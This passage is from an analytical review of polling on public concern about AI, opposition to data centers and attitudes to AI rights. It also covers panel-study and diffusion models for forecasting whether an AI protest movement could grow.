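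A seven-point gap is small for American politics, and a movement could still draw on both parties. However, the gap looks much wider for strong worry. In YouGov's September poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. If committed supporters come mainly from people with strong views, an AI movement could lean heavily toward one party even though ordinary concern is bipartisan.

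### What the wording does

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys with random samples. More people were negative than positive in every survey, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the answers offered. Pew lets people say they are equally concerned and excited. In 2026, 37% chose that answer, while 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% chose harm and 34% good. Quinnipiac's negative share is nearly the same as Pew's, but its positive share is almost four times as large. The lack of a middle answer probably explains much of this difference, though it is also easier to expect some good from AI than to feel excited about it.

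Leaving out the middle group makes concern about AI look more widespread. Of the people who lean one way in Pew's survey, 85% are more concerned than excited. Gaskell's figures for the "decided public" made European opposition to GM food look larger in the same way.

Pew reverses the order of its first two answers for some respondents, so that neither benefits from always coming first. Roser excluded polls that anyone can volunteer for, because they can be very inaccurate. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked a random sample the same question, the figure was 3%. YouGov's respondents also join its panel by choice, so its party figures deserve less weight than Pew's.

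### Extinction, jobs and speed

General concern covers several distinct worries. In September 2026 Quinnipiac's pollsters asked people how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In response, 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the total, 73%, in its headline. Roser reasonably takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk, but the pollsters raised the danger themselves, and people need little conviction to say they are somewhat concerned about something that could potentially happen. The 38% is a better guide to how many people might act, though far fewer will. A Quinnipiac adviser, the computer scientist Brian O'Neill, adds that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others.

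Americans have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. Pew found that 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% expected it to create more. Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%. Only 27% of workers in Gallup's survey worry about their own jobs. Because a personal grievance makes people readier to protest, Gallup's figure may be more useful to follow.

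In a September poll by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, 64% of adults said AI is moving too fast (reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). Half of registered voters said the same in a poll that month for a new group founded by Alex Bores, a former candidate for Congress whom the AI industry had campaigned against. The two results differ by about 14 points, as much as the entire jump in Pew's series, so a forecaster should compare each pollster only with its own earlier results.

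People want something done about the pace of AI development, but not necessarily what protesters are asking for. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults want the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans would slow development but not stop it, and are hopeful about AI's contribution to science. PauseAI's demand for a halt therefore goes further than typical opinion. The AP-NORC poll also found little confidence in either party to manage AI. This could leave room for an independent movement, but it could equally persuade people that taking part would be pointless.

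### Other countries

Concern about AI is unusually high in the United States, which makes it hard to generalize from US polls to other countries. In a 2025 survey of 25 countries, reported in Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI*, the median share of adults who were more concerned than excited was 34%. The share was about half in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. The lowest shares were 16% in South Korea and 19% in India, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

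Pew's 2026 survey of 37 countries found that concern had grown in some places and was especially widespread in high-income countries (Lippert 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). Expectations of job losses follow the same pattern (Southern 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*). South Korea's low level of concern in 2025 shows that wealth alone doesn't make people worry.

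Five days after Pew's report, Gallup published a survey in which more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of 37 countries, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). The two results seem opposed but can both be true, because Pew asks people to weigh excitement against concern, and someone can have warm feelings about AI while expecting it to eliminate jobs. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) describes excitement and nervousness as nearly equal worldwide and often present in the same people. Such people may sign a petition for safety rules but are unlikely to join a boycott. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) notes that Western countries had high levels of worry even in Gallup's survey, so a movement against AI risk would more likely begin there.

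### Why concern hasn't become salience

Gallup regularly asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents answer in their own words and can name more than one problem, so the July answers add up to 133% (Gallup, 2026). The category closest to AI is "advancement of computers/technology". Gallup's *Most Important Problem* lists it at 1% or less in every poll from January through July 2026, and still at that level into the autumn. Results published in May, which go back to November 2025, also never put it above 1% (Gallup, 2026).

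Some worry about AI may be counted in other categories. Gallup might count the answer "AI is taking our jobs" under unemployment, but that category drew only 1% to 3%. Even if all of those answers were about AI, the combined figure for AI and unemployment would be at most 4%, below the 5% cutoff for salience. The cost of living is a larger category, at 11% in July, and would probably include someone angry about a data center's effect on electricity bills. The 28% who named the government might include people who think politicians are failing to control AI. We can't tell from Gallup's categories how many such people there are, but very few Americans name AI itself unprompted.

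AI ranks low even when pollsters include it in a list of issues. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last when Bores's pollsters gave 1,502 registered voters a list of 13 issues. Earlier in the year, in April, 6% of senior congressional staffers expected AI or data centers to be among voters' top three issues, compared with 93% for the cost of living (Punchbowl News, *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026).

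Low salience doesn't rule out a mass movement, though. The environment and abortion each stood at 1% in Gallup's July poll, and both causes have had large, durable movements in the United States. A small, committed minority can sustain a movement while most people are more concerned about other issues, such as prices. The low figure for AI is stronger evidence about elections and legislation than about marches, because politicians pay attention to what large numbers of voters put first.

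### The fall in support for data centers

Opinion about data centers has moved much faster than opinion about AI. In a September 2025 poll that Fortune (2025) cites, 44% of Americans would have welcomed a data center nearby. By August 2026, support was about 15% and opposition 75% in a survey by the energy news site Heatmap, according to Alexander (2026) in *American opposition to AI grows*. Common Dreams' *'I've Never Seen This'* (2026) reports that support fell across all demographic groups. Opponents outnumbered supporters even among Republicans, the least opposed group.

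If the two polls are comparable, support fell by about 29 points in less than a year. Pew's measure of concern about AI rose by only two points between June 2025 and June 2026, so growing worry about AI alone can't explain a drop that large.

The reasons people give also support the view that data center protests are mainly siting disputes. In a July Fox News poll, 70% opposed data centers and 30% favored them. Opponents mostly cited energy and water, and far fewer cited dislike of AI. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centers a "convenient proxy" for arguments about inequality, billionaires and the economy. People may well resent billionaires and mention water when a pollster asks. But that resentment could shift to something else next year, so a forecaster shouldn't count it as support for controls on AI.

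Opinion changed so quickly that anyone who had extrapolated from the 2025 poll would have badly misjudged 2026. The step forecast could fail in the same way, because concern about AI in general could change as suddenly if people linked it to something as local and visible as an electricity bill.

### The November 2026 midterms

By early September, campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million on advertisements that mentioned data centers, according to MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). How much the issue appeared to matter to voters depended on the question pollsters asked. In an NBC News poll in October, 3% named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country, but in exit polls a few weeks later, more than half of voters called them a major factor in their decision.

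Most of the difference probably comes from the response options. A voter can name only one most important issue but can call any number of issues a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that even 3% is a large increase from 2024, when practically nobody would have given that answer. That is true, but 3% is still below the cutoff for salience, and it measures concern about data centers rather than AI.

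The 2026 midterm results suggest that opposition to AI may have helped Democrats. They won control of Congress, and pro-AI political funding groups struggled to turn their money into victories (Chow, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026). Democrats who took hard-line positions on data centers also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). But Republicans were unpopular for many other reasons, and most Republican voters in the CBS exit polls opposed having a data center in their area and still voted Republican.

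The advocacy group Climate Power says its own exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). But Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, which left little to gain from attacking them. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more likely to run these ads. Neither the poll nor the comparison of candidates can isolate how data centers affected the vote.

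Local ballot measures are better evidence, because people vote directly on the issue. Voters decided 41 measures about data centers, most of them proposing bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning, and the side opposed to data centers won 39. Voting on an issue is a form of mobilization, and a forecast based only on demonstrations would miss opponents who voted but might never have joined a march. The places that voted were not a random sample, since a measure usually reaches the ballot where people already object.

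## Panel studies and models of moral change

The share of people who worry about AI can rise in three ways. Some people may change their minds for good. Others may react briefly to the news or answer survey questions carelessly. And as older people die, younger people with different views take their place, a process called generational replacement.

Ordinary polls can sometimes rule out generational replacement because it is slow. Concern about AI jumped between two Pew surveys taken only about eight months apart. About 1% of the adult population turns over in that time, so nearly all of the rise must have come from people changing their answers. A panel with at least three waves of interviews is needed to find out whether those changes lasted.

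### A three-wave example

Suppose 1,000 people say in three surveys whether AI worries them, and 200 of them change their answer between the first and second. If all 200 changed their minds for good, they will all repeat the new answer in the third survey. If their underlying views stayed the same and only their answers varied, about half will repeat it, however strongly each person leans toward one answer. Someone who says yes with probability p each time has a p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² chance of changing and then keeping the new answer, and the same chance of changing and then changing back.

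Now suppose that 130 of the 200 keep the new answer. If L people changed their minds for good, and half of the others kept the new answer by chance, then L + (200 − L)/2 = 130, so L is 60. These 60 people are 6% of the sample, compared with the 20% who changed their answers.

Two surveys are not enough to calculate how long a change in opinion lasts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared the answers that 89 people gave before and after an event at Harvard. Their average estimate of the existential risk from AI rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nobody surveyed them again, so the increase could have lasted for years or faded within days.

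### Settled views and lasting changes

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested two models of how adults answer the same question over time. In the active updating model, people start from their last answer and add the effect of whatever has happened since:

y_it = y_i,t−1 + v_it

Here y_it is person i's answer in wave t, and v_it is the effect of new experiences. Each change becomes the starting point for the next answer. In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed tendency, U_i, and events move the answer only temporarily:

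y_it = U_i + v_it

A third equation combines the two models and predicts the third answer from the first two:

E(y_i3) = α + φβy_i2 + (1 − φ)βy_i1

The expected third answer is a constant (α) plus a weighted mix of the two earlier answers. φ is the share of the weight given to the second answer, and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third. If views are settled, both earlier answers are equally informative and φ is 0.5. If people update, the second answer already includes everything useful in the first, and φ moves toward 1. For someone who rates their worry about AI at 2 out of 5 and then at 4, with α at 0 and β at 1, the settled model predicts a third answer of 3 and the updating model predicts 4.

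Kiley and Vaisey applied the equation to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Between 2006 and 2014, three panels each took the survey three times over four years. The settled model better described 75 of the questions, about 40%. The other 108 showed some updating, but usually not much. Most values of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6.

Kiley and Vaisey give the example of a question about whether abortion should be legal after rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two waves, and 147 of those kept the new answer in the third. Chance alone would lead about 129 to keep it, so Kiley and Vaisey count the other 18, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. That is probably too low, because the figure of 129 assumes that none of the 257 had changed for good. The method used in the invented example gives 2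 × 147 − 257 = 37 people, or 1.6%, about double their count. By Kiley and Vaisey's count, lasting change stayed below 1% for most questions and never exceeded 5%. Even if those limits are doubled, there was very little lasting change over two years.

The same researchers repeated the test with a different statistical method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021). They analyzed each question separately in each panel, which gave 536 cases. The results favored the settled model in 71% of cases and the updating model in 16%, and were inconclusive in the rest. Only three questions showed updating in all three panels, those about reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to bars.

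Other researchers think this understates how much adults change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six long-running panels and points to growing evidence that people's attitudes change after major life transitions, which a four-year panel mostly misses. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that the disagreement comes from asking whether people change instead of how much. Neither objection supports the idea that large numbers of adults routinely change their minds for good within a year or two.

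### Where people did change

The exceptions are more useful for a forecast about AI than the average.

| Subject | What the panels showed | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gay rights | Lasting change on all six questions | Very high salience, and political leaders changed position |
| Legalizing marijuana | Little lasting change, though national opinion shifted a lot | Generational replacement |
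| Confidence in the executive branch | φ of 0.95 in the panel that spanned a change of president, 0.57 in the next | The question referred to a different administration |
| Party identification | Lasting change at all ages | People matched their party to their ideology, and changing party is a public act |
| Liberal or conservative identity | No lasting change after age 30 | People settle it early |

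National totals can mislead about how opinion changes. Support for gay marriage and legal marijuana rose considerably, and the two trends would look much alike in a repeated cross-section. But many individuals changed their minds about gay marriage, while support for marijuana grew mostly as younger generations replaced older ones. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that high salience and social movement activity can speed up lasting change. This means a movement could create much of the settled concern about AI that it needs, instead of waiting for it. But few issues can be that prominent at once, and very few Americans name AI as the country's most important problem.

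The result for the executive branch may be the closest parallel to AI. The wording of the question stayed the same, but the president changed. Similarly, "AI" now refers to something different than it did in 2021, when most people had never used a chatbot. People may therefore have permanently changed their answers without changing their attitude to technology.

Changes in behavior were more likely to last than changes in private opinion. Someone who starts going to church meets people there who expect to see them again, and someone who buys a gun still has it two years later. By the same logic, people who join a group that campaigns about AI are more likely to stay concerned than people who only tell a pollster they are worried. A forecaster should therefore give more weight to a thousand new members who attend meetings than to a small rise in concern in a poll.

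One weakness of the method is that φ doesn't change when an event makes everyone more worried by the same amount. The change shows up in α instead. This matters a great deal for AI, because the jump in concern in 2023 may have been partly a shock of this kind. A forecaster who ran the test on AI and got a φ of 0.5 couldn't conclude that concern would fall back.

### Which side gains

Kiley and Vaisey's models describe how people change but not which side of an argument will gain support. In 2019 Pontus Strimling and colleagues proposed that opinion moves toward the side with better arguments about harm and fairness. Liberals judge moral questions mostly by those two standards, while conservatives also care about authority, loyalty and purity. Arguments about harm and fairness can therefore persuade almost anyone, while arguments about authority, loyalty and purity persuade mainly conservatives.

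To measure the quality of the arguments, the researchers gave people a list of general moral arguments. Participants ticked those that justified their own position on an issue, and then those that could plausibly justify the opposite position. The researchers say that the side people connect more often with harm and fairness has a "harm-fairness connection advantage". The model predicts that this side will be more popular among liberals, will gain support among both liberals and conservatives, and will gain it faster if its advantage is larger. These predictions all held with high accuracy in 44 years of polling on moral issues.

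A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that 20% of people support a position, that each year 6% of its opponents hear an argument that wins them over, and that 2% of its supporters go the other way. Support in the following year is

p_next = p + 0.06(1 − p) − 0.02p

Support rises to 51% after ten years and eventually levels off at 0.06/(0.06 + 0.02), or 75%, whatever the starting point. If people discuss the issue half as often, both rates halve and support reaches only 38% after ten years. Strimling told Nautilus that the process "can't work unless people are actually discussing it."

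Later research supports parts of the model. People in the United States, the United Kingdom, Brazil and Israel largely agree about which arguments support which positions, and so do liberals and conservatives. This makes it less likely that participants attributed better arguments to whichever side was already winning. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025), 375 people read moral arguments on nine issues. The results fit the assumption that people change their views more readily in response to the kinds of arguments they consider morally relevant.

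This seems to conflict with Kiley and Vaisey's finding that adults rarely change their minds permanently. In the invented example, about 5% of the population changes its mind in the first year, which would have stood out in the General Social Survey panels. Both findings can be true if arguments mainly persuade young people who are still forming their views, so that the better-supported side gains through generational replacement. Strimling's polling data can't distinguish this from persuasion of adults, because they show that the predicted side gained but not who changed.

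The model also covers only moral disagreements, and much of the disagreement about AI risk is factual. Two people can agree that human extinction would be terrible and still disagree about whether AI could cause it. Opinion on new technologies has been less steady than the model suggests. Swedish support for GM food, for instance, rose sharply and then collapsed within six years, although the moral arguments had hardly changed.

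### Moral concern for AI and fear of it

The Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey is the longest-running survey on AI rights, though it is a repeated cross-section rather than a panel. It asks Americans how much they care about various AI systems, whether they feel threatened by AI, and which protections they would support for sentient AI.

| Sample | Interviews | People | Support for a ban on developing sentient AI |
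|---|---|---|---|
| Nationally representative | November–December 2021 | 1,232 | 58% |
| Nationally representative | April–May 2023 | 1,169 | 62% |
| Nationally representative | November–December 2024 | 1,099 | 66% |
| Prolific, an online recruitment platform | November–December 2024 | 1,510 | 57% |

The first two waves of the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) came before and after the release of ChatGPT, but only nine of 93 comparisons between them showed a statistically significant change. People felt more threatened by AI, thought sentient AI was more likely within 100 years, and attributed more mental ability to existing systems, especially the ability to think analytically. Moral concern rose significantly for only one kind of AI, companion robots that resemble animals.

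Support for protecting sentient AI fell slightly over the same period, though by too little to rule out chance. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that attention to the dangers of AI may make people less willing to protect it. In 2021 they had also found that people who were more cautious about AI development tended to be less concerned about future sentient AI.

The evidence for a trade-off between fear of AI and moral concern for it is weak. The two 2024 samples point the other way, because the nationally representative sample felt more threatened by AI than the Prolific sample and also had more moral concern for it. Someone can fear a powerful system and still think tormenting it would be wrong. A panel could test for the trade-off directly by checking whether the people whose fear rose were also those whose concern fell.

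Support for a ban on sentient AI rose eight points in three years to 66%, and the increase was about twice the margin of error for such a change. This support is particularly hard to interpret because people might want the ban either to prevent AI systems from suffering or to protect humans from them. A forecaster therefore can't count the 66% as support for AI rights.

General sympathy is also much more common than support for legal rights. In 2023, 71% of respondents agreed that sentient AIs "deserve to be treated with respect", while 38% favored legal rights for them. Both questions were about AIs that can feel, and in 2024 only 17% of the nationally representative sample believed that any already existed. Another 38% weren't sure.

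### How much the sample matters

Researchers who study attitudes to AI often recruit through Prolific because it is quick. In 2024 the AIMS team put the same questions to a Prolific "Representative Sample" and to another sample. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) report in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* that the two samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions. The choice of sample seems to have affected the answers far more than the arrival of ChatGPT did. Support for the ban differed by nine points between the samples, more than it had risen since 2021.

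The Prolific users were more liberal, less religious and much more familiar with AI. Sixty-four percent had talked with an AI or robot, compared with 29% of the nationally representative sample. The measured differences between the samples explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern, so correcting for them would leave most of it. The nationally representative sample also scored higher on all six of the survey's main indices, from mental ability to threat. This may be because its members were more inclined to agree with statements or choose high numbers, in which case some of their apparent moral concern for AI reflects how they answer surveys.

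A forecaster who compared a Prolific study from one year with an AIMS wave from another could therefore find a trend where none exists. Pauketat and colleagues also warn that a message may persuade Prolific users but not the general public, because vegetarians and people without a religion are overrepresented on the platform.

### Panels that follow the same people

Pew's surveys on AI are more like a panel study than they appear from the published totals. Everyone in the August 2024 survey belonged to the American Trends Panel, a standing group that Pew recruits from randomly selected home addresses (Pew Research Center, 2025). Some members probably answered the question about excitement and concern in several years, so anyone able to link each member's answers across years could run Kiley and Vaisey's test.

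*Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* (2026) checked four Pew surveys from 2021 to 2024 for repeated AI questions and found only two subjects that appeared in three of them. It reports an average answer of 2.27 in both 2021 and 2024 to the question about excitement and concern, which suggests no change. But those averages match Pew's percentages only if "more excited" counts as 1, "more concerned" as 2 and "equally both" as 3. With "equally both" in the middle of the scale, as it should be, the average rises from 2.19 to 2.40.

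A few research teams have followed the same people over time. The German research institute IWM surveyed one group six times over a year for *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction*, asking about trust in AI, confidence in using it and willingness to engage with it. Six waves are enough to separate lasting change from noise, but these questions don't measure support for regulation. Someone can trust a chatbot's answers and still want the government to restrict the company that makes it. The sixth survey, *AI Trends Wave6 Survey*, was open only to people who had completed the previous five, and those who lost interest in AI may have been the first to drop out.

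*The next media fueled moral technology panic* comes closer to testing how public concern arises. It combined a panel survey with an analysis of news stories about ChatGPT to compare what people might have read with how their views changed. The interviews began only after ChatGPT's launch, so they don't show what participants thought beforehand. A Finnish study did collect views from before the launch, interviewing the same 1,226 people four times between 2021 and 2024, but it asked about the use of AI in fields such as medicine and recruitment.

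The largest recent panel suggests that attitudes to AI depend partly on attitudes people already held. For *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI*, Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 8,806 people in six European countries in three waves. People who consistently trusted political institutions, especially the European Union, had more positive and fewer negative attitudes to AI. The researchers think people use trust as a shortcut for judging a technology they know little about. If so, opinion on AI may be steadier than one would expect for a new technology, because people already know whether they trust the institutions that are supposed to control it.

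None of these panels has yet shown how many people became worried about AI and stayed worried. Asking panel members about AI rights three years in a row would be just as valuable, since almost all the evidence on that subject is cross-sectional.

### Predictions for AI risk

If the settled model applies to AI risk, alarming news will raise concern for a while and people will then return to their usual view. In Pew's results, however, concern has stayed near its 2023 level. Constant news coverage could be keeping it there, but the updating model explains the plateau more simply, because people who learned about AI in 2023 would have kept their new view. A quiet year for AI news would help distinguish the two explanations, since concern should fall if coverage is sustaining it, but there hasn't been one.

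Generational replacement won't add much to general concern soon, because concern among adults under 30 is still four points lower than among those aged 65 and over. If each age group kept its current views and young adults replaced a fifth of the population over ten years, all from the oldest group, overall concern would fall by about 0.8 points. The recent rise among young adults matters more for how long concern lasts, because people can keep views they form early for decades. Kiley and Vaisey found more updating among people aged 30 or under on 14 questions but less on eight others, so youth alone is not a reliable sign that a new opinion will last.

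Strimling's model would probably predict growing support for some restrictions on AI, since it is easy to argue about layoffs, accidents and harm to children in terms of harm and fairness. Opponents of restrictions can use the same terms, for instance by arguing that a pause would delay medical treatments. Nobody seems to have measured which side of any AI question has the advantage, although doing so would take only a short survey and would improve the forecast.

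### Predictions for AI rights

Opinion on AI rights is less settled than opinion on AI risk. When 40% of people aren't sure whether a sentient AI is possible, many of their answers about how to treat one are probably guesses. In Kiley and Vaisey's terms, β would be low, so neither model could predict much. The small changes between the first two AIMS waves don't contradict this, because individual answers can change a lot while the average stays the same.

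In Strimling's model, support for AI rights depends on whether people come to believe that AI systems can be harmed. If they do, supporters can make the kind of argument that has won before, and support should grow first among liberals and later among conservatives. If they don't, arguments about harm will favor opponents, who can point to people hurt by AI or to the danger of losing control of it. The model was built for issues such as gay rights, where everyone already agreed that the people concerned could suffer, and it doesn't explain how a society comes to agree on that.

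Opinion on gay rights also shifted quickly because political leaders changed their positions and the issue was constantly in the news. Neither is true of AI rights yet. On this evidence, opinion on AI rights is more likely to change slowly through younger generations than quickly through adults changing their minds, unless a prominent case or a change in expert opinion forces people to take a side.

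## Mathematical models of how opinion and protest spread

Panel studies examine people one at a time, but people also influence each other. Someone who would never start a march may join one that several friends have already joined. Diffusion models describe this influence with equations, and can explain how two countries with the same level of concern could end up with a mass movement in one and almost no protest in the other. The equations apply to both AI risk and AI rights, though the inputs would differ.

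### The Bass model

In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass published *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, a model of when people first buy a product such as a color television. The number of new buyers in each period is

(p + qN/M)(M − N)

M is the number of people who will ever buy the product and N is the number who already have, so M − N people are left. Each of them has a chance p of buying without influence from earlier buyers, plus an additional chance qN/M that comes from imitation and grows as N rises. For a protest movement, M would be the number of people who will ever take part, p would be the chance that someone joins because of the news or their own convictions, and q would measure how strongly participants draw in others.

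Suppose that M is 100,000, p is 0.03 and q is 0.38. At first, people join at a rate of 3,000 per period. When half have joined, the rate for those left is 0.03 + 0.19, or 22%, which adds 11,000. When 90% have joined, it is about 37%, but only 10,000 people are left, so about 3,700 join. If people join continuously, the peak comes at

t = ln(q/p)/(p + q)

which is about 6.2 periods, when 46% have joined. *Product Adoption and Diffusion* gives average values of 0.0007 to 0.03 for p and 0.38 to 0.53 for q. Within those ranges, the peak could come after anything from 5 to 17 periods.

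Bass tested the model on historical sales of eleven products, and it predicted the size and timing of the peak well. According to *Diffusion of New Products*, the same pattern has since appeared in many other products and countries. But a forecaster who needs an answer before the peak has to estimate M from early data, and multiplying out the formula shows why that is so hard:

pM + (q − p)N − (q/M)N²

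While N is small, the last term is close to zero, so early data determine only pM and q − p. Very different movements can have the same values of both. The table compares two such movements.

| Periods elapsed | Total joined if M = 100,000 (p = 0.03, q = 0.38) | Total joined if M = 1,000,000 (p = 0.003, q = 0.353) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 8,500 | 8,700 |
| 3 | 15,100 | 15,800 |
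| 5 | 33,100 | 39,900 |
| 7 | 54,900 | 85,400 |
| Eventually | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

After three periods, about halfway to the smaller movement's peak, the totals differ by 5%. Even a movement with no upper limit would have reached only about 15,900. The counts of July's march in San Francisco differed by a factor of two, so nobody could tell these movements apart using protest counts of that quality.

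The model also cannot represent a movement that fails, because if p is above zero, all M people eventually join and nobody leaves. That is reasonable for refrigerator purchases but not for protest, where many people come once and never return. A forecaster could use the model to estimate how quickly a movement will grow, but only after deciding that it will grow and how large it will get.

### Granovetter's thresholds

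Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, that brings in the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

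If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the person with a threshold of 0 still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The two crowds are almost identical, with average thresholds of 49.5 and 49.51, but Granovetter points out that a newspaper would probably report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second.

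The general rule is

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

where r(t) is the share of people who have joined by time t, and F[r(t)] is the share whose thresholds are no higher than that. If 20% have joined and 35% of people have thresholds of 20% or less, 35% will have joined at the next step. The process stops when F(r) equals r.

The spread of thresholds can matter as much as the average. Granovetter modeled a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with a mean of 25. As the standard deviation increased to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six. Just above that point, it jumped to nearly 100. The average threshold had not changed, but the wider spread meant that more people had very low thresholds and could start a riot and keep it going. A movement about AI could therefore begin while average concern stays flat, if a minority becomes much more willing to act.

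Chance also affects whether a riot spreads. Suppose that every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common in a city, and that crowds of 100 form at random. About 37% of the crowds will contain nobody with a threshold of 0, and another 14% will contain exactly one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1. So in about half of the crowds, at most one person riots, although the same population can also produce a riot that everyone joins. This makes case studies hard to interpret, because researchers who compare a country that had a movement with one that didn't will usually find some difference between them, even if the real cause was chance.

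### Networks

People in Granovetter's square can all see each other, but most people pay more attention to their friends. Suppose 48 people in a crowd of 100 have joined. Someone with a threshold of 50% who weighs everyone equally won't join. But if 15 of their 20 friends are among the 48, and each friend counts double, they perceive 63 participants out of 120, or 52.5%, and join.

*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) defines a person's threshold as the share of their own contacts who must act before they do. People are "vulnerable" if one active contact is enough to make them act. With a threshold of 18%, someone with five contacts is vulnerable because one contact is 20% of the total, but someone with six isn't because one is about 17%.

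A single person can set off a huge cascade only if vulnerable people are well connected to each other. When everyone has the same threshold φ, the condition is

Σ k(k − 1)p_k > z, summed over every k up to 1/φ

where p_k is the share of people with k contacts, and z is the average number of contacts. If the threshold is 18% and everyone has five contacts, the left side is 20 and the right side is 5, so a cascade can spread. If everyone has six contacts, nobody is vulnerable and the left side is zero. As a rough guide, *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) gives the rule that large cascades need a threshold below one divided by the average number of contacts.

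Having more contacts can therefore make people less likely to act. If people act only once 18% of their contacts have, large cascades occur in random networks only when people have between about one and six contacts on average. With fewer, too few people are connected, and with more, one active contact is too small a share of most people's contacts to reach the threshold. For example, someone who follows 300 people online and sees one of them at an AI march has seen about 0.3% of them act, far below 18%.

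Near the upper end of the range, Watts started 1,000 simulated cascades. Of these, 999 stayed small and one spread through almost the whole network. Nothing about its starting point would have distinguished it beforehand. If protest works similarly, the event that triggers a movement about AI may be no more alarming than many that triggered nothing, and studying the event itself will explain little. Real behavior usually fits this pattern less neatly. *Computational Human Dynamics* (2019) notes that thresholds also matter when adoption spreads widely without one sudden cascade from a single starting point.

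### Complex contagion

*Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) distinguishes simple contagions, which can spread to a person from one source, from complex contagions, which require contact with at least two different sources. Colds and football scores spread as simple contagions, and repeated contact with one source makes transmission more likely. If a virus has a 10% chance of spreading at each meeting, 20 meetings with one carrier give a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, chance of infection. In a complex contagion, repeated contact with the same source doesn't help. For example, someone who wants to see two friends march before joining a protest will stay at home however often one friend asks.

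There are good reasons to expect protest to spread as a complex contagion, in which people typically join only after seeing several others do so. Taking part is often safer and more useful when others do it, and a claim is more believable when several people repeat it. Friends who join also make a cause look respectable, and excitement builds in gatherings.

Distant acquaintances are good at spreading news because they link groups that otherwise have no contact. But one such link isn't enough to spread a complex contagion, a behavior that people adopt only after several of their contacts have. Suppose everyone needs two active contacts, and two nurses at one hospital have joined a campaign. A nurse at another hospital who knows only one of them won't join, but one who knows both will. If a colleague of hers also knows one of the first two, that colleague now has two active contacts and joins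 as well. Centola and Macy call such a set of overlapping links a wide bridge. In their simulations, the more active contacts people needed, the less random long-distance links helped, and too many of these links could stop the spread entirely.

A large but scattered online following may therefore spread news about AI without spreading participation, while a smaller union may get more of its members to act. But online groups aren't always scattered. *Complex contagions* (2022) points out that people on sites such as Facebook can form wide bridges over long distances. The #keep4o campaign could have spread this way if its participants followed many of the same accounts.

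The result also depends on how strictly people wait for a second contact. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) finds that long-distance links speed up the spread if people sometimes act before reaching their thresholds. Nobody appears to have measured how often people act early in this way when deciding whether to join an AI protest.

### Hidden preferences

Starting in 1989, the economist Timur Kuran argued that revolutions surprise everyone because people hide what they think. Under a repressive government, many people praise leaders they privately oppose, which Kuran called preference falsification. They risk losing their jobs or freedom if they speak out, but staying silent is also uncomfortable. People speak out when the discomfort of staying silent outweighs the danger, and the danger falls as more people speak.

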